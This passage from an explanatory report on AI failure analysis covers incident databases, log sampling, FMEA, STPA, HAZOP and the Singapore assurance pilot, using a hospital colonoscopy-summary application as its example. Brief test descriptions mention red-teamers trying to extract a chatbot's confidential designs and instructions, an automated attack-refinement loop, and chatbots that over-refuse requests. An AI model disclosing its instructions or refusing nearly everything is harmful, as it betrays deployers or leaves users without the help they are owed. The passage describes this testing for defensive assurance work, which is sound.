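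Finding the cause of a failure is hard even with complete logs. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) notes that logs can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). AI models that review these logs tend to settle on a plausible cause before they have looked at all the evidence. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a way to check a diagnosis. The investigator names the step where the run went wrong and proposes a different action. The software restores the state just before that step, substitutes the new action and lets the agent continue alone. It repeats this several times and counts how often the agent completes the task. If the agent keeps failing, the proposed change was probably not enough.

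The causes of failure also differ between uses. *AgentRx* (2026) sorted 170 failed runs from four settings by root cause. Misreading a tool's output caused 21% to 34% of failures in each setting, but unclear user requests caused a third of failures in one setting and none in two others. Teams can therefore use a list of causes from somebody else's agent as a source of ideas, but its percentages may not carry over to their own.

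### What the public records leave out

Incident databases don't record how often people used a system without trouble. Reported incidents may rise because systems have become more dangerous, more people use them, or journalists have become more interested. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, yet the OECD's monitor shows incidents falling as a share of all AI news.

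Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. This increase could mean that chatbots had become more dangerous or that more people were talking to them about suicide and self-harm, so the researchers estimated how many such conversations took place in the United States.

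| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, the number of bad responses grew while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. The estimates are rough, since they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. The researchers' model put the probability that use had grown and the risk per conversation had fallen at only 58.6%. Still, the estimates make it hard to defend any conclusion based only on the number of entries.

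The cases that reach a database are also unrepresentative. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and tell others, and then an editor or a program has to pick up the report. Suppose an AI-written summary gives the wrong colonoscopy interval and the patient develops cancer six years later. The doctor may put it down to bad luck, and the case could go unreported because nobody thinks of the summary. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases relying on press coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

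Editors' choices also affect which incidents get listed. Atherton's list for May to July 2026 has a cluster of incidents in Kosovo, partly because he searched the local news there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Reports also tend to lack technical detail. For 390 of their 487 records, Kumar and colleagues found nothing in the sources on whether safeguards had worked. This limits what researchers can conclude about causes. Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 incidents involving children and found that harm occurred more often alongside misuse, poor governance or an unsuitable setting than alongside defects in the model. That supports looking beyond the model, but the records may understate model defects, because reporters can see a missing age check more easily than a flaw in training data. The researchers call their results on failure modes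 provisional because agreement between coders was only moderate.

### Duties to report serious incidents

Mandatory reporting could reveal some of the missing cases. The European Union's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must report to the EU's AI Office. The deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026). The Act's obligations take effect in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems. Deployers therefore need to check which obligations already apply to them.

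The reports may be of little help to outside assessors. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers and very severe events, as will New York's from 2027. As of May 2026, the researchers knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents. They therefore knew of no such requirement in Singapore, although a hospital there may have to report medical errors under other rules.

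### Reading a sample of logs

A deployer can fill part of the gap with its own logs, which record the uses that went well and those that didn't. For the colonoscopy application, a useful log would contain both original reports, the extracted facts, the summary, the version of the model and instructions, and any changes the clinician made.

Reviewers usually start by reading some cases and describing each problem in their own words. They then group the descriptions into categories, define each category and apply the categories to more cases. Jiao and colleagues used a similar method for public incidents. After a pilot, two people coded each incident separately, and the team measured their agreement on 150 randomly chosen incidents before settling the differences. The hospital could do the same with two clinicians, and any category they often disagreed on would need a clearer definition.

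Which cases reviewers read matters as much as how they code them. Reading cases in which a clinician changed the interval is the quickest way to find errors, but it leaves out the errors clinicians missed. A random sample of all cases includes both kinds. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the application handles 1,000 reports in a month and clinicians change 50 of the intervals. Reviewers read all 50 and a random 150 of the other 950, and find that the application was wrong in 30 of the changed cases and 3 of the 150 unchanged ones.

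The reviewers found three errors in a random sample of 150 unchanged cases, a rate of 2%, which suggests about 19 errors among all 950 unchanged cases. Adding the 30 errors found in the other 50 cases they reviewed gives an estimated total of 49, or 4.9% of the month's reports. Dividing all 33 errors found by the 200 cases reviewed would give 16.5%, which is too high because the reviewers deliberately read more of the suspicious cases. Clinicians seem to have missed 19 of the estimated 49 errors, which is more worrying than the overall rate, and a complaints file would not have revealed this. The estimate of 19 could easily be half or twice as large, because it is based on only three errors.

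Small samples often miss rare failures. If a failure affects 1 report in 200, a random sample of 200 has about a 37% chance of containing no example (0.995^200). Reading more cases helps, but specialists' time is scarce. A model judge could screen every log and flag suspicious cases for a person to review, as long as people also read some of the cases it doesn't flag.

Logs also contain sensitive information. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete records for a limited period, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or the use is particularly risky. A limited period may be too short for the hospital, because the harm from too long an interval may take years to appear. The hospital could keep the model's version, the extracted facts and the recommended interval in the patient's medical record, which it has to preserve anyway, and delete the rest sooner.

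Before the launch, the hospital has no logs of real use, but it can review past follow-up letters to see which mistakes people made without the application. Even a long log contains only failures that have already happened. A new laboratory template or model version may cause new ones, and the team needs a formal hazard analysis, which starts from how the system works, to anticipate them.

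## Deriving failure modes step by step

In a hazard analysis, a team works through a description of the system, along with the material from interviews, incidents and logs, and reasons about what could go wrong at each point, including failures that have never happened. Three methods from safety engineering help structure this work. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team considers how each step of a process could fail, one at a time. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), it examines who controls what, and with what information. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), it applies a short list of guide words, such as "no" and "late", to whatever passes through the system.

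### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers used FMEA on military technology as early as the 1940s and later on the Apollo missions, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) recount in *From Silos to Systems*. Carmakers in Europe and North America require it of their suppliers, and hospitals use it for risky procedures such as radiotherapy. The team starts with the small parts of a system or process and works out what a failure in each would do to the whole. The steps below largely follow the account by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*:

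1. List the functions of the system or the steps of the process.
2. List the ways in which each could fail.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how often the failure is likely to occur.
5. List the existing controls and score how hard it would be to detect the failure in time.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the "risk priority number".
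7. Decide what to do about each failure, starting with the highest numbers.

The detection scale is easy to get backwards. In *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a study of how a hospital handles tissue samples during operations, a high score means that staff would probably not notice the failure. The steps in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* reverse the scale, which would give the lowest scores to the failures that are hardest to notice.

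An FMEA for the colonoscopy application might include these rows. All the entries and scores are illustrative.

| Step | Failure | Effect | Cause | Existing control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the facts | The summary omits the number of polyps | The interval may be too long | The report describes each polyp in a separate paragraph and gives no total | The clinician may look at the report | 8 | 4 | 7 | 224 |
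| Work out the interval | The instructions contain an outdated guideline | Every patient whom the change affects gets the wrong interval | Nobody is responsible for updating the instructions | A yearly review | 7 | 3 | 8 | 168 |
| Write the summary | The wording is awkward | The clinician reads more slowly | The model copies phrases from the reports | The clinician notices at once | 2 | 9 | 2 | 36 |

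The omitted count gets a 7 for detection because a fluent summary doesn't look incomplete. The outdated guideline gets an 8 because every summary would match the hospital's own instructions. Awkward wording is very common here, but it does little harm and is easy to notice.

The column for causes is probably more useful than the scores. The omitted count and the outdated guideline can both lead to a patient going home with the wrong date, but better extraction would fix only the omitted count. To keep the guideline current, the hospital has to make someone responsible for updating it.

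The scores are often little more than opinions. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, where staff first scored 34 failure modes while working separately. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points. The staff then met and agreed on final scores, but the uncertainty behind their differences may have remained.

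### Why multiplying the scores misleads

Suppose the application occasionally attaches one patient's laboratory report to another patient's summary, and the team scores this 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, which gives a product of 100. Suppose it also sends some summaries to the wrong clinic's inbox, which delays the appointment letter by a few days, and the team scores this 4, 6 and 5, which gives a product of 120. A team that starts with the highest product would deal with the late letters before the mixed-up reports, even though a mixed-up report could kill a patient.

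Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why multiplying the scores is a mistake. The scores are ranks, which put failures in order but don't measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplication treats it as if it were. For example, a failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 has the same product, 192, as one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the product for the milder failure but only 24 for the more serious one.

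In 2019 the American and German car industry trade bodies published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number, the product of the scores, with an "action priority", according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). The team looks up its scores in a table, which gives a high, medium or low priority. Severity has the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must improve the controls or write down why the existing ones are acceptable, according to *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a manual from the software company Relyence.

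Quality Digest (2020) illustrates the reason for the change with two manufacturing faults whose scores both multiply to 240. The factory usually catches the first, which can kill the customer if it escapes, and usually misses the second, which can only annoy people. The older practice had a partial safeguard, since teams had to give attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its multiplied score.

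Hospitals have been slower to change. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025) examined 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* and found that most still multiplied the scores. Some studies set fixed cut-offs for high-risk failures, which ranged from below 100 to 150 or more, and 16 studies added a separate severity threshold. The reviewers advise against comparing the numbers between hospitals because scales, definitions and local procedures differ.

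An action priority table avoids the bad arithmetic, but the team still has to guess the scores that go into it. For a new AI system, the occurrence score is usually the least reliable of the three. It seems more honest to leave that score blank until there are test results, and to use a simple rule in the meantime. For example, the hospital could test every failure that might lead to a missed cancer, however rare the team thinks the failure is.

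### What an FMEA team can overlook

Shebl and colleagues also checked whether FMEA teams find the failures that really happen. In 2009, two teams at large English teaching hospitals analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. A researcher who followed staff on the wards confirmed that both teams had described the main steps correctly. The researchers then compared the teams' failures with 22 relevant reports in the hospitals' incident database. Nine of the reports described failures that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine concerned doses that patients never received, which was the most common type of failure in the database. The teams' estimates of how often failures occur also bore little relation to the number of reports.

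Incident reports are incomplete, so the teams' estimates may have been better than the comparison suggests. The omitted doses are harder to excuse because the same hospitals had the records. A team can avoid this kind of gap by reviewing past incidents and logs before it finishes the table.

Time is another limit. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. They dropped seven of the other topics because participants didn't have time.

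Khlaaf objects to relying on FMEA for AI at all. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures come from the design, so they recur whenever the same conditions arise. She adds that analyzing components separately cannot reveal failures that emerge from their interactions, and recommends methods, such as STPA, that cover the whole system.

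Her objection is strongest against the occurrence score. An outdated guideline, for instance, affects nobody before the guideline changes and every patient the change concerns afterwards, rather than a random 3 patients in 1,000. The objection is weaker against listing steps and asking how each could fail, because the steps can include what people do. Several such analyses have covered the Radiation Planning Assistant, an automatic radiotherapy planning program from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which experts listed 290 possible failures, and inadequate human review of the plans was among the greatest risks.

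### System-theoretic process analysis

In the early 2000s, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a different model of accidents. In her model, safety depends on how people, machines and organisations control one another, so an accident can happen even when no part has broken. She and John Thomas later developed STPA from this model. The colonoscopy details in each of STPA's four steps below are illustrative.

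The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is a cancer that an earlier examination would have caught, which could result from a return date later than the guidelines call for. Another is an injury during an unneeded procedure, where the hazard is a return date that is too early. The team also draws a boundary around what it can influence, which includes the hospital's instructions, interface and clinic rules but not how Anthropic trains Claude.

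Next, the team maps the control structure. A controller is any person, organisation or program that acts on something else. It needs feedback on the effects of its actions, and it relies on a "process model", its representation of the thing it controls. Engineers usually draw the control structure as a diagram with the most powerful controllers at the top, but a table can hold the same information.

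| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic managers | The clinicians' work | Set the rules for checking summaries and the time for each patient | The number of corrections and complaints |
| Maintenance team | The application | Write the instructions and approve new versions of the model | Test results and error reports |
| Clinician | The patient's follow-up | Set the return date | The summary, the two reports and, years later, the next examination |

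The application is not in the first column because it only advises, but the rules for its use can change that. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed a program that warns doctors about possible blood infections in premature babies, and found that it effectively became a controller once a hospital required doctors to use it. If clinicians at the colonoscopy clinic had to justify every departure from the recommended interval, the application would belong in the first column too.

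In the third step, the team considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The following table shows these for the clinician's action of setting the return date.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when it should | The clinician sets no date because the summary left the interval blank |
| The controller acts in a way that creates a hazard | The clinician sets a date ten years ahead for a patient who should return in three |
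| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The clinician sets the date before the laboratory report arrives |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The clinician leaves the old date in place after the laboratory has corrected its report |

A full description of a failure mode names the controller, the action, the kind of error, the circumstances and the hazard. For example, the clinician sets a return date ten years ahead when the laboratory has found a tubulovillous adenoma, so the patient returns later than the guidelines call for.

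Finally, the team writes causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might act this way. The model may have misread the report, the clinician may misunderstand what the application does, or the feedback that would correct this misunderstanding may be missing. Each scenario leads to a safety requirement.

Such scenarios can reveal a failure that occurs even though every component works. Suppose doctors read both original reports when the hospital introduces the application. The summaries are nearly always right, so the doctors make few corrections. Managers take the small number of corrections as a sign that checking is easy and book more patients into each session. After some months, most doctors read only the summary.

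The model is as accurate as it was in testing, the interface displays what it should, and no doctor has broken a rule. In the invented figures used earlier, the number of patients who go home with the wrong date rises from one a month to five. Corrections fall to zero, which looks like an improvement to the managers.

An FMEA team that lists the parts of the application would record nothing, because no part has failed. A more careful team might list "the doctor compares the summary with the reports" as a step and "the doctor doesn't" as a failure, but that row would not show that the falling number of corrections encourages managers to cut the time for checking, which makes checking rarer still. The control structure shows this loop. The managers' only feedback is the number of corrections, which falls both when the application improves and when doctors stop checking. The hospital could require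 a second clinician to compare a random sample of summaries with the reports each month and show the results to doctors and managers.

### Guide words

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry, where engineers ask what would happen if a pipe carried no liquid, too much of it or the wrong kind. They combine each flow with a fixed set of guide words and discuss the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes both HAZOP and FMEA in a catalogue of strategies for systems built on language models, where the flow is usually information. The table applies some of these guide words to the facts about polyps that pass from the reports to the clinician.

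| Guide word | Possible deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The summary doesn't give the number of polyps |
| More | The model counts three fragments of one polyp as three polyps |
| Less | The model counts two polyps out of three |
| As well as | The summary adds a size that neither report contains |
| Other than | The model reads "TVA" as a tubular adenoma |
| Late | The laboratory report arrives after the clinician has set the date |

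The guide words are simple enough to use in an FMEA when the team lists how a step could fail. If Shebl's teams had applied "no" to the dose of an antibiotic, they would probably have thought of the doses that patients never received. But many combinations reveal no failure modes, and a team still needs someone who knows what "TVA" means.

### Studies of these methods on AI systems

There is little evidence on how well the methods work for AI. In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people from six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Most interviews took about an hour. The interviewers introduced FMEA and STPA, and the participants described how they might use them.

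The participants liked the structure that both methods offered. They pointed out that FMEA has no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. STPA does better on this, but they expected it to require more training and more cooperation between teams. They could easily name failure modes but doubted they could find all of them. Some also questioned how either method would work for a model with no defined use or very many uses. These were first impressions, because nobody carried out an analysis, and only two of the 30 participants were engineers.

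Rismani, Dobbe and Moon did carry out STPA, on three systems: the infection warning program, software that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. For the warning program, they got their information mainly from one meeting and a published paper. For the insulin software, they met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

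The four steps worked for all three systems, with some changes. The researchers had to include losses other than injury, such as the loss of patients' privacy or artists' creativity. They also found causal scenarios that traditional STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what the system can do and leaves the safeguards inadequate. Feedback between teams was often missing, for instance when developers trained a model on data that another group had collected years before.

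The study shows that STPA can be applied to quite different kinds of AI, but not that it finds more hazards than other methods. The lead author did each analysis and the research team judged its usefulness, although they checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. They didn't run an FMEA on the same systems or follow those systems to see which hazards led to accidents.

Radiotherapy has a longer record, and some of its newer machines use AI. In the review by Hindmarsh and colleagues, 75% of the studies used FMEA and 10% used STPA. One study applied both to radiosurgery, which aims precise beams at a small target. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, and STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions with 472 causal scenarios. Several scenarios can describe causes of the same failure, so these counts don't make STPA the better method. The reviewers conclude that the two methods focus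 on different aspects of risk and can lead analysts to different causes and remedies.

They also found that most of the recommended remedies added to the staff's workload. More than half of the studies proposed extra checks, while very few proposed redesigning the process so that the error could not occur. This is a reason not to answer every row of the colonoscopy application's table with "the clinician will check". Each new check leaves less time for the others, and a hurried clinician may stop doing any of them properly.

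Since no study has measured which method finds more failures in an AI system, the choice depends mainly on what the system is like:

- FMEA suits a fixed process with clear steps, such as extracting facts from a report and applying a guideline. It is less useful inside the model, where engineers can't easily separate one function from another.
- STPA suits systems in which people, organisations and software act on each other's decisions. It seems particularly suitable for AI agents, because their tool calls are control actions.
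- HAZOP suits the points where information passes from one step or person to the next.

A small hospital team could first draw the control structure, to make sure the analysis includes clinicians and managers, and then write an FMEA for the most important steps, using the guide words as prompts.

### Reusing earlier analyses

Because these methods take so much time, organisations try to build on earlier work. VDA QMC recommends "baseline" FMEAs, which record the lessons of earlier products and serve as the starting point for new ones. *Pattern-based AI Risk Assessment* (Ikhsan, Kiesling et al., 2025) proposes something similar for AI. Its library links common parts of AI systems to typical risks, so an entry for hallucination is automatically added for any system that uses a language model to generate text. The team assessing the system then adds the users, decisions and consequences specific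 to its own use.

Their example is a program that uses a language model to sort terms into categories. Filing a wrist bone under the forearm could lead to the wrong treatment in a hospital, while misfiling a product would lose an online shop some sales. The example shows how the method works, but the researchers haven't tested whether it saves time or finds more risks. Reuse probably works best for the causes of a failure, which often stay the same, and worst for its severity.

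### Language models as aids to hazard analysis

Language models can also suggest failures. Farsight, a tool for people who build applications by writing prompts, used a language model to suggest possible uses, affected people and harms. More recent studies have tested language models on formal hazard analyses. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such work, concludes that language models speed up the writing and can suggest new failures, but score them inconsistently and need a person to check the results.

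Nair and colleagues tested this on the Radiation Planning Assistant. Physicists, quality engineers and software developers, all with at least three years' experience with the program, each chose one of four language models and asked it for failure modes. Some gave it the user manual, and others asked about particular risks, such as data-handling errors. The models produced 190 suggestions. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant, including one about a type of scan the program doesn't support. Another 67 were duplicates. The remaining 79 were failures that earlier expert analyses had not listed.

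Most of the 79 failure modes were minor. When the experts scored them without seeing the models' scores, the average product was 36, and only three passed the threshold of 125 from an earlier study. All three concerned responsibility: staff skip a quality check because they think the software has done it, staff assume that a colleague is responsible, or nobody has the job of checking the outlines of organs and tumours. Two groups of users in South Africa considered these failures plausible but thought their own procedures made them less likely.

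The most serious of the three resembles the case of the doctor who stops reading the reports, so the models did identify an important kind of failure. Whether it was new is debatable, because an earlier expert analysis had already listed missing quality checks, although it attributed them to excessive trust in the program's output. The study also had no comparison group. A few experts meeting again without language models might have found some of the same failures, especially because the program and its users had changed since the earlier analyses.

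The models were much worse at ranking the failures. Their average product was 110, about three times the experts' figure, mainly because they rated the failures as more severe and harder to detect. The order differed too. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.53 on an index where 0.5 is expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' ranking isn't necessarily right, since people who know a program well may be too confident that they would notice its mistakes. But a team that used the models' ranking to choose which failures to test first would end up with a very different list from the experts'.

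*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of risk ratings in the car industry. Its 3,000 cases come from workshops in which certified safety engineers analysed one malfunction, a car that accelerates when it shouldn't. Each case describes the road, the weather, the speeds and the other people present. Nine language models had to describe the dangerous event, name the people at risk, and then rate how often the situation arises, how serious the harm would be and whether the driver could avoid it. An international standard turns these three ratings into a risk class, ranging from no special safety requirements to very strict ones.

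With three solved cases in the prompt, all nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. But the best model scored only 0.20 for how well its account of the event matched the engineers' account of the causes and circumstances. A model judge gave these scores, and its ratings agreed closely with those of human engineers on a sample of 180 outputs.

In one example, the engineers had described a car that accelerates by itself on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's version left out the slope and the distance, and added an invented detail, that the road was straight. The model may not have been given the slope, since it is missing from the scenario as the paper prints it. The printed scenario does include the distance, which affects whether the driver has time to brake.

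The models were mostly poor at assigning risk classes. The best macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones, was 0.261 out of 1. The models had particular trouble judging whether a driver could avoid the accident. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers thought the driver could probably avoid the accident, but the model rated it as harder to avoid, which put the case two risk classes too high. Simple rules that the researchers wrote for comparison rated drivers' ability to avoid accidents more accurately than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

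Underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. When the prompt contained only solved cases, the models put 14.9% of the cases that needed special safety measures into the class that needs none. When the models also had to write out their reasoning, the share rose to 41.0%. A longer explanation may therefore make a rating look more trustworthy when it is worse.

*SAFARI* doesn't test whether models can discover failures, because the malfunction is part of the input. It also covers only one malfunction, so the scores may not apply to other hazards or to medicine. Newer models may do better at both tasks. Still, Nair and colleagues found a similar weakness with different models in a different field. In both studies, the models' assessments differed from the experts' on whether a person could stop the failure in time. In a hospital, this depends on how the clinic works, and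 a model won't have that information unless somebody provides it.

For now, language models seem most useful for adding to a list that people have already written. The hospital team could give several models its description of the use and its control structure, and ask for failures at each step and for each guide word. Someone would then remove the duplicates and the suggestions that don't apply, which made up more than half of the total in Nair's study. The clinicians should score the rest without seeing the models' ratings, and compare each description with the real process to find circumstances the model left out or made up.

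## Turning the list of failures into tests

A hazard analysis of the colonoscopy application might produce forty possible failures, such as "the summary omits the number of polyps." To test for a failure like this, the team still has to decide which reports to feed in, what to measure, who or what will grade the output, and how good the result must be. Some failures can't be tested by feeding in reports. For example, the team has to study real users to find out whether doctors will stop reading the original reports after six months.

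### The Singapore pilot

The Global AI Assurance Pilot produced a detailed public account of how organisations make these decisions. AI Verify Foundation and its parent, IMDA, launched the pilot in February 2025. It matched 17 organisations that had applications built on language models with 16 specialist testing firms. One pair was Changi General Hospital and SoftServe.

The testers had to come from outside the organisation and test the whole application, not just its model. Sixteen of the applications were already live, although seven of these were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve applications were for an organisation's own staff and five were for customers or the public. The most common tasks were summarising text (15 applications), retrieval-augmented generation (13) and extracting data from documents (12).

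Each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers worked on some of them. Inaccuracy was the most common risk, at 15 applications, followed by unsafe content and breaches of use-specific rules at nine each, reputational damage and unfair bias at five each, and security and improper disclosure of data at three each.

Testers drew on four kinds of test, and many combined several of them.

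| Kind of test | Applications | What it is for | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10 | Unusual but innocent situations | Guardrails AI invented types of traveller and had a language model write large numbers of questions for Changi Airport's chatbot |
| Data specific to the use | 9 | The application's ordinary task | SoftServe used the hospital's past reports |
| Red teaming | 7 | Deliberate attacks | Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot disclose confidential designs and its own instructions |
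| Public benchmarks | 5 | Risks that many applications share | AIDX ran general content safety benchmarks on a health chatbot |

According to the report's summary, data specific to the use was the most common kind, but the chart shows simulation in one more application. The grader counts also differ slightly between the text (14 applications with model judges, 13 with human reviewers and 10 with fixed rules) and the table (13, 14 and 9). By either count, most testers used both people and model judges.

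The most common problem was finding or generating suitable test data, which affected 13 of the 17 applications. Technical access or speed was a problem for five, confidentiality for five, seeing what happened inside the application for four, and getting experts' time for four. In three cases, testers struggled because the same input gave different outputs.

Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. The participants spent so long deciding what to test that they had limited time to run the tests. Most used a few hundred test cases, while two testers used tens or hundreds of thousands.

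The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows which tests people chose but not which ones found serious failures. The popularity of simulation is therefore no evidence that it works better than red teaming. Several of the lessons come from guest articles by firms that sell testing tools or services. These firms know the practical problems well but have a commercial reason to recommend more testing. Some testers were also reluctant to reveal their methods, and the organisers took this into account when writing the report.

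IMDA used the pilot and comments from more than 60 companies to write its Starter Kit. The guide recommends testing the application's final output first and then its components. IMDA lists public benchmarks for a few common situations, such as questions about Singapore's law. It lists none for biased decisions or data leakage, because it considers both too dependent on how an application is used.

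### Choosing the data, the metric and the grader

The next table shows what a test plan for the colonoscopy application might look like. All the entries are illustrative.

| Failure mode | Test data | Metric | Grader | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary gives the wrong number of polyps, or none | Past reports, including many that describe each polyp separately and give no total | Share of summaries with a wrong or missing number | A rule that compares the number with an expert's answer | Fewer errors than doctors make on the same reports |
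| The model reads "TVA" as a tubular adenoma | Reports that use the laboratory's abbreviations | Share of misreadings for each abbreviation | A rule | None |
| The summary supplies a size that neither report contains | Past reports from which a tester has deleted the size | Share of summaries that state a size | A rule | None |
| The application combines two patients' reports | Pairs of reports with different patient numbers | Share of pairs that it accepts | A rule | None |
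| The wording could mislead a clinician | A random sample of summaries | Share with misleading wording | A model judge, checked against clinicians | At most 3% |

Past cases are usually the most realistic test data, but they rarely come with correct answers. Even though the hospital had the records it needed, its experts still had to label them. Past cases also include too few rare situations and may contain private information.

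Testers can get more tests from a small set of cases by altering them. The testing firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries for an assistant that helps investigate money laundering and introduced missing values, wrong numbers and logical errors. At the hospital, a tester could delete a polyp's size from a report and check that the summary now gives the size as unknown. The tester knows the right answer without asking a specialist, because the change determines it.

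A language model can also write test cases. For a public chatbot about road safety, Verify AI had a model generate questions from the document the chatbot bases its answers on. This is quick, but it will probably produce few questions that the document doesn't answer, which are the ones a chatbot is most likely to answer with made-up information. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends checking synthetic cases with experts and comparing them with logs of real use.

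Red teaming can also be partly automated. PRISM Eval tested the airport's chatbot with a program that writes an attack, uses a model to score the reply, and then refines the attack. The tests covered six kinds of harmful content, including misinformation and hate. Such a program can try far more attacks than a person can, but it searches only for the kinds of behaviour people specify.

The metric has to match the failure, and metrics with the same name can measure different things. AI Verify Foundation warns that "faithfulness" can mean either that the source supports everything in the output, or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If a summary states that the doctor removed a polyp completely, and neither report mentions whether any of it remained, the summary meets only the weaker definition. The hospital needs the stricter one for facts that affect the patient's return date.

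Other metrics from the pilot also miss some failures. Standard Chartered's testers measured robustness by giving the application the same input several times and calculating how similar the drafts were. This can miss a reversed meaning, because two almost identical drafts can differ in the word "not". For the airport's chatbot, AI Verify Foundation lists the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. That figure usefully complements any test of harmful content, because a chatbot can avoid harmful answers by refusing nearly everything.

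Rules are the cheapest graders and give the same result every time. They work when the right answer is a number, a date or a choice from a list, but they may reject a correct answer with unexpected wording. A rule that looks for "2 polyps" would fail a summary that mentions "two polyps" unless someone had written it to accept both. Model judges handle free text better, but their mistakes are less predictable. People are the most reliable graders overall, but few organisations can afford to have specialists read thousands of outputs.

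### Testing inside the colonoscopy application

The application normally produces a paragraph with eight facts and a recommended interval. To make rules usable, the hospital changed its instructions slightly so that the model also gave the facts in a fixed format. SoftServe put the experts' answers in the same format and wrote programs to compare the two. AI Verify Foundation describes five planned tests:

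- Test A compares each extracted fact with the expert's answer.
- Test B compares the recommended interval with the expert's answer.
- Test C checks whether the extracted facts are consistent. If the model found no adenomas, for example, it should not give a size for the largest one.
- Test D checks whether the recommendation follows from the extracted facts under the guidelines.
- Test E checks whether the experts' own answers are consistent. The testers did not run it during the pilot.

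These tests show more than a single score for the summary. Suppose a metric gives equal weight to all eight facts, and 20 of 100 summaries omit the number of polyps but are otherwise correct. Those 20 summaries score 87.5% each and the others 100%, so the average is 97.5%, even though one summary in five lacks a fact that can decide the follow-up interval. Under the US guidelines, a patient with two small tubular adenomas should return in seven to ten years, but a patient with four should return in three to five years.

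In Test A, accuracy would be 80% for the number of polyps and 100% for the other facts. The hospital could then fail any summary that gets a critical fact wrong and report the share that pass, which here is 80%.

Combining the tests also helps locate the fault.

| Facts | Recommendation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The application worked on this report |
| Correct | Wrong | The model misapplied the guidelines |
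| Wrong | Wrong, but it follows from the wrong facts | The model misread the report |
| Wrong | Correct | The error made no difference this time, or a second error cancelled it out |

The last row includes the cases in which the Changi testers found a correct interval but wrong facts. For example, if a summary gives the size of an 18 mm tubulovillous adenoma as 8 mm, the recommendation is still three years, because the type of polyp alone requires it. The hospital should count such cases as failures, since the same misreading of a tubular adenoma could delay the next examination by years.

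Tests inside the application have their own weaknesses. The programs checked the facts in the special format, while clinicians read the paragraph. A model could list the right number of polyps in the special format but omit it from the paragraph, so testers should also compare the two. SoftServe's rules for the guidelines didn't cover every edge case, which could make a correct recommendation look wrong. Because the testers didn't run Test E, they may have counted some of the experts' mistakes as model errors.

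Testers can also find a fault by isolating a component. The hospital could give the model the experts' facts and ask only for the interval, which would show how well it applies the guidelines when it doesn't have to extract the facts itself. IMDA also suggests running the application with and without a component, such as a filter, to see what difference it makes. This extra work makes most sense where errors have serious consequences. For an assistant that drafts internal newsletters, checking the final text is probably enough.

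### Calibrating a model judge

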